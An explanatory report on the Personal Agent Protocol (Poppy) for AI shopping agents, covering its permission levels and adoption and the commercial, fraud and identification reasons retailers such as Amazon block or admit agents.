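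The most ambitious attempt to treat agents as authenticated principals is Personal Agent Protocol (Poppy), which Meta and Sierra, a maker of AI customer service agents for companies, announced on 6 October 2026. The partners include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*). OpenAI, Visa and Cloudflare joined three days later, but according to poppy.md, the announcements up to 11 October don't mention Amazon, Google or Anthropic.

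The standard's website, Personal Agent Protocol, presents Poppy as a middle option between blocking an agent and letting it log in with all of its user's permissions. A company can set several levels of access, so a hotel could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the user signs in, and take a booking only with the user's approval.

The website's main example is a customer who asks an agent to return a jacket. The agent reads a file called poppy.json on the shop's site. The file lists the ways to sign in and the routes the shop offers: its web pages, a direct interface for programs, or its own AI agent. The agent can ask about returns as a guest. When the shop needs to see the order, the customer signs in on the shop's own page and chooses what the agent may do. The shop then gives the agent access within those limits, and the customer or the shop can cancel that access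 later.

In the first draft, customers could only let the agent read their account, change it, or both. Version 1.0, from mid-November, allows finer permissions. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reproduces a sample file in which a shop has one permission for seeing orders, another for changing them and a third for saved addresses. The shop can also mark a permission as allowing irreversible changes.

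Sierra named three companies that were putting Poppy into use. One, the lender Synchrony, was still exploring how to use it. The other two already give agents specific rights.

| Company | What an agent may do | Limit on money |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | Check balances, review transactions, sort spending, organise receipts, request transfers | Mercury sends money only after the request passes the account's approval policy |
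| Turkish Airlines | Look up fares and flight status, open a booking with its reference and the passenger's surname, look for business-class upgrades for loyalty members | The user approves before paying |

Companies in the same industry treat agents differently. JPMorgan Chase keeps agents out of accounts, citing security, while Mercury deals with some of the same danger by checking each transfer. Delta won't let agents book, but Turkish Airlines lets them do everything up to the payment. JPMorgan is a much bigger target than Mercury, so the risks may differ, but security concerns alone don't force a company to block every agent.

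Poppy is still unfinished. It went through four drafts in a month, according to Lane's *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (2026). Sierra says that every Shopify store now publishes a Poppy file automatically and that Muse looks for one on every site it visits. But when PyTorchKR checked three Shopify stores and Mercury on 17 November, all four had files for version 0.4, which an agent built only for the new, incompatible version 1.0 couldn't have used. A site's Poppy file is therefore poor evidence that agents can shop there.

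Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, are also still future work. If the company allows it, an agent may still sign in with the user's own password, the practice Poppy is supposed to replace.

Visa runs another standard, the Trusted Agent Protocol, which Stripe and Shopify have also joined. Dina calls the two standards rivals. They overlap, but Visa's mainly proves an agent's identity on each request, while Poppy mainly deals with the user's permission, so a cautious shop would want both.

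### Why sites choose differently

Advertising gives Amazon a strong reason to keep agents out. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest dental chews ignores the sponsored ones, and Amazon earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about 10% of its revenue, according to TechSpot.

Suppose a shop makes $3 on each order and another $1 from advertisements shown to customers as they browse. An order through an agent brings in only the $3. Blocking agents makes the shop more money if over 75% of the affected customers return and shop by hand. A shop that people visit out of habit might get that many back, but one they have barely heard of would lose nearly all of them.

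Amazon treats agents as adversaries. It takes nearly 40% of US online spending, and 90% of its shoppers begin their searches on its site, according to Modern Retail. Ginzburg (2026) warns in *If you block an AI agent, you are teaching it to recommend* that agents stop sending customers to sites that block them. Ginzburg runs an AI company and so isn't neutral, but the warning is probably right about small shops.

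AI assistants also sent shops fairly few customers until recently. In November 2025, ChatGPT supplied about 36% of the clicks Walmart got from links on other sites, but those clicks made up less than 5% of Walmart's visits, so ChatGPT accounted for less than 2% of all visits. Its share may be much higher now, and if it keeps growing, shops that block AI assistants will turn away more customers.

Retailers also want to keep control of the customer relationship. Scot Wingo, who advises retailers on AI shopping, told Modern Retail that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet". Walmart has the same worry, but it responds by admitting Muse and hiding the customer's shopping history from it.

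Amazon has its own rival agents. Its assistant Rufus answers shoppers' questions, and a feature called Auto Buy makes a purchase when the price drops. Amazon says customers who use Rufus are 60% more likely to finish a purchase, but Rufus may not be the cause, because people who ask questions about a product may already be closer to buying it.

Another feature, Buy for Me, shows other companies' products in Amazon's search results and, if a customer wants one, sends Amazon's AI agent to order it from the company's website. The Information reports that some small retailers objected because Amazon had listed their products without permission, sometimes with out-of-date information. Amazon replied that retailers can opt out at any time and that the feature is an experiment to help sellers reach new customers.

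This weakens Amazon's complaint about Muse but doesn't invalidate it. Amazon faults Meta for using its store without notice, yet it didn't ask those retailers first either. However, Amazon lets a retailer opt out, while Meta refused when Amazon asked to be left out. Inaccurate information is also a problem on both sides, since Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has criticised other companies' shopping agents for getting prices and delivery times wrong.

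Fraud and disputes give sites a less self-interested reason for caution. According to Rijo, Cloudflare argued in a November paper that the website usually bears the cost when a customer disputes an agent's order or someone abuses a password. Agents also put more load on servers because they can work around the clock and do many things at once. If an agent compares prices at 50 shops before it buys from one, the other 49 have served its visit without making a sale.

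A site can also charge for access instead of refusing it, as Yelp already does. Neely suggests reading Yelp's policy as "a price list, not a principle". Galilee and colleagues describe a system in which agents pay a fraction of a cent per page, so that a recipe site could earn money from visitors who never see its advertisements. Cloudflare, which sells services for this, forecasts that such a site could become profitable.

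### Would better identification end the blocking?

Identification should reduce accidental blocks. If Walmart can verify that a visitor is Muse, it can exempt Muse from the checks meant for abusive bots. Identification also makes agreements like the ones above easier to enforce, because a site can't reliably give Muse special treatment without recognising it.

Identification won't end deliberate blocks. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, but it had also asked Meta to remove the store from Muse altogether, and signing Muse's requests wouldn't satisfy that demand. Amazon was still on Marketplace's November list of retailers that block agents, after Meta had begun to sign some of Muse's requests. Meta signed relatively few of them, so this isn't a clean test, but there's no sign that identification changed Amazon's mind.

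Signatures make it easier for a site to refuse agents for commercial reasons. Amazon could block Muse at checkout and admit the agent of a company that had agreed to share its revenue. Yelp could check which visitors had paid. Galilee and colleagues present the ability to support some agents and block others as a benefit of their tools. Human customers would benefit too, because a site that can identify Muse by its signature has less need for crude checks that also catch people.

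Agents could still end up with more access than they have now if sites refused them more selectively. A bank that blocks every agent because it can't control what they do might let a verified one read balances. Jassy said in late 2025 that Amazon was talking to makers of shopping agents and expected to "find ways to partner" with them. That would be easier if Amazon could recognise their agents. Each site would still decide which agents to admit, unless the law required it to let them in.

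The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas have proposed something close to that. In Rinehart's summary, users would have a right to send an agent that works through their own browser and login, acts only at their direction, identifies itself as an agent for a specific user, and collects no more data than the transaction needs. Fradkin and Imas reason that if people may hire a human personal shopper, they should be able to use an AI one.

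Rinehart objects that the government would have to override private contracts, and that sites would have to rebuild their systems before anyone had agreed on standards. Rinehart adds that a human shopper is slow, while an agent can run many copies of itself. The speed objection is the easiest to answer, because a site that knows which customer an agent represents can limit that customer's requests. The cost to sites is harder to dismiss, particularly for a small shop that would have to support agents even if they brought it no business.

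Even this proposal wouldn't have forced Amazon to admit Muse. Muse runs on Meta's computers rather than in the user's own browser, so it fails the first condition, and in September it didn't identify itself either.
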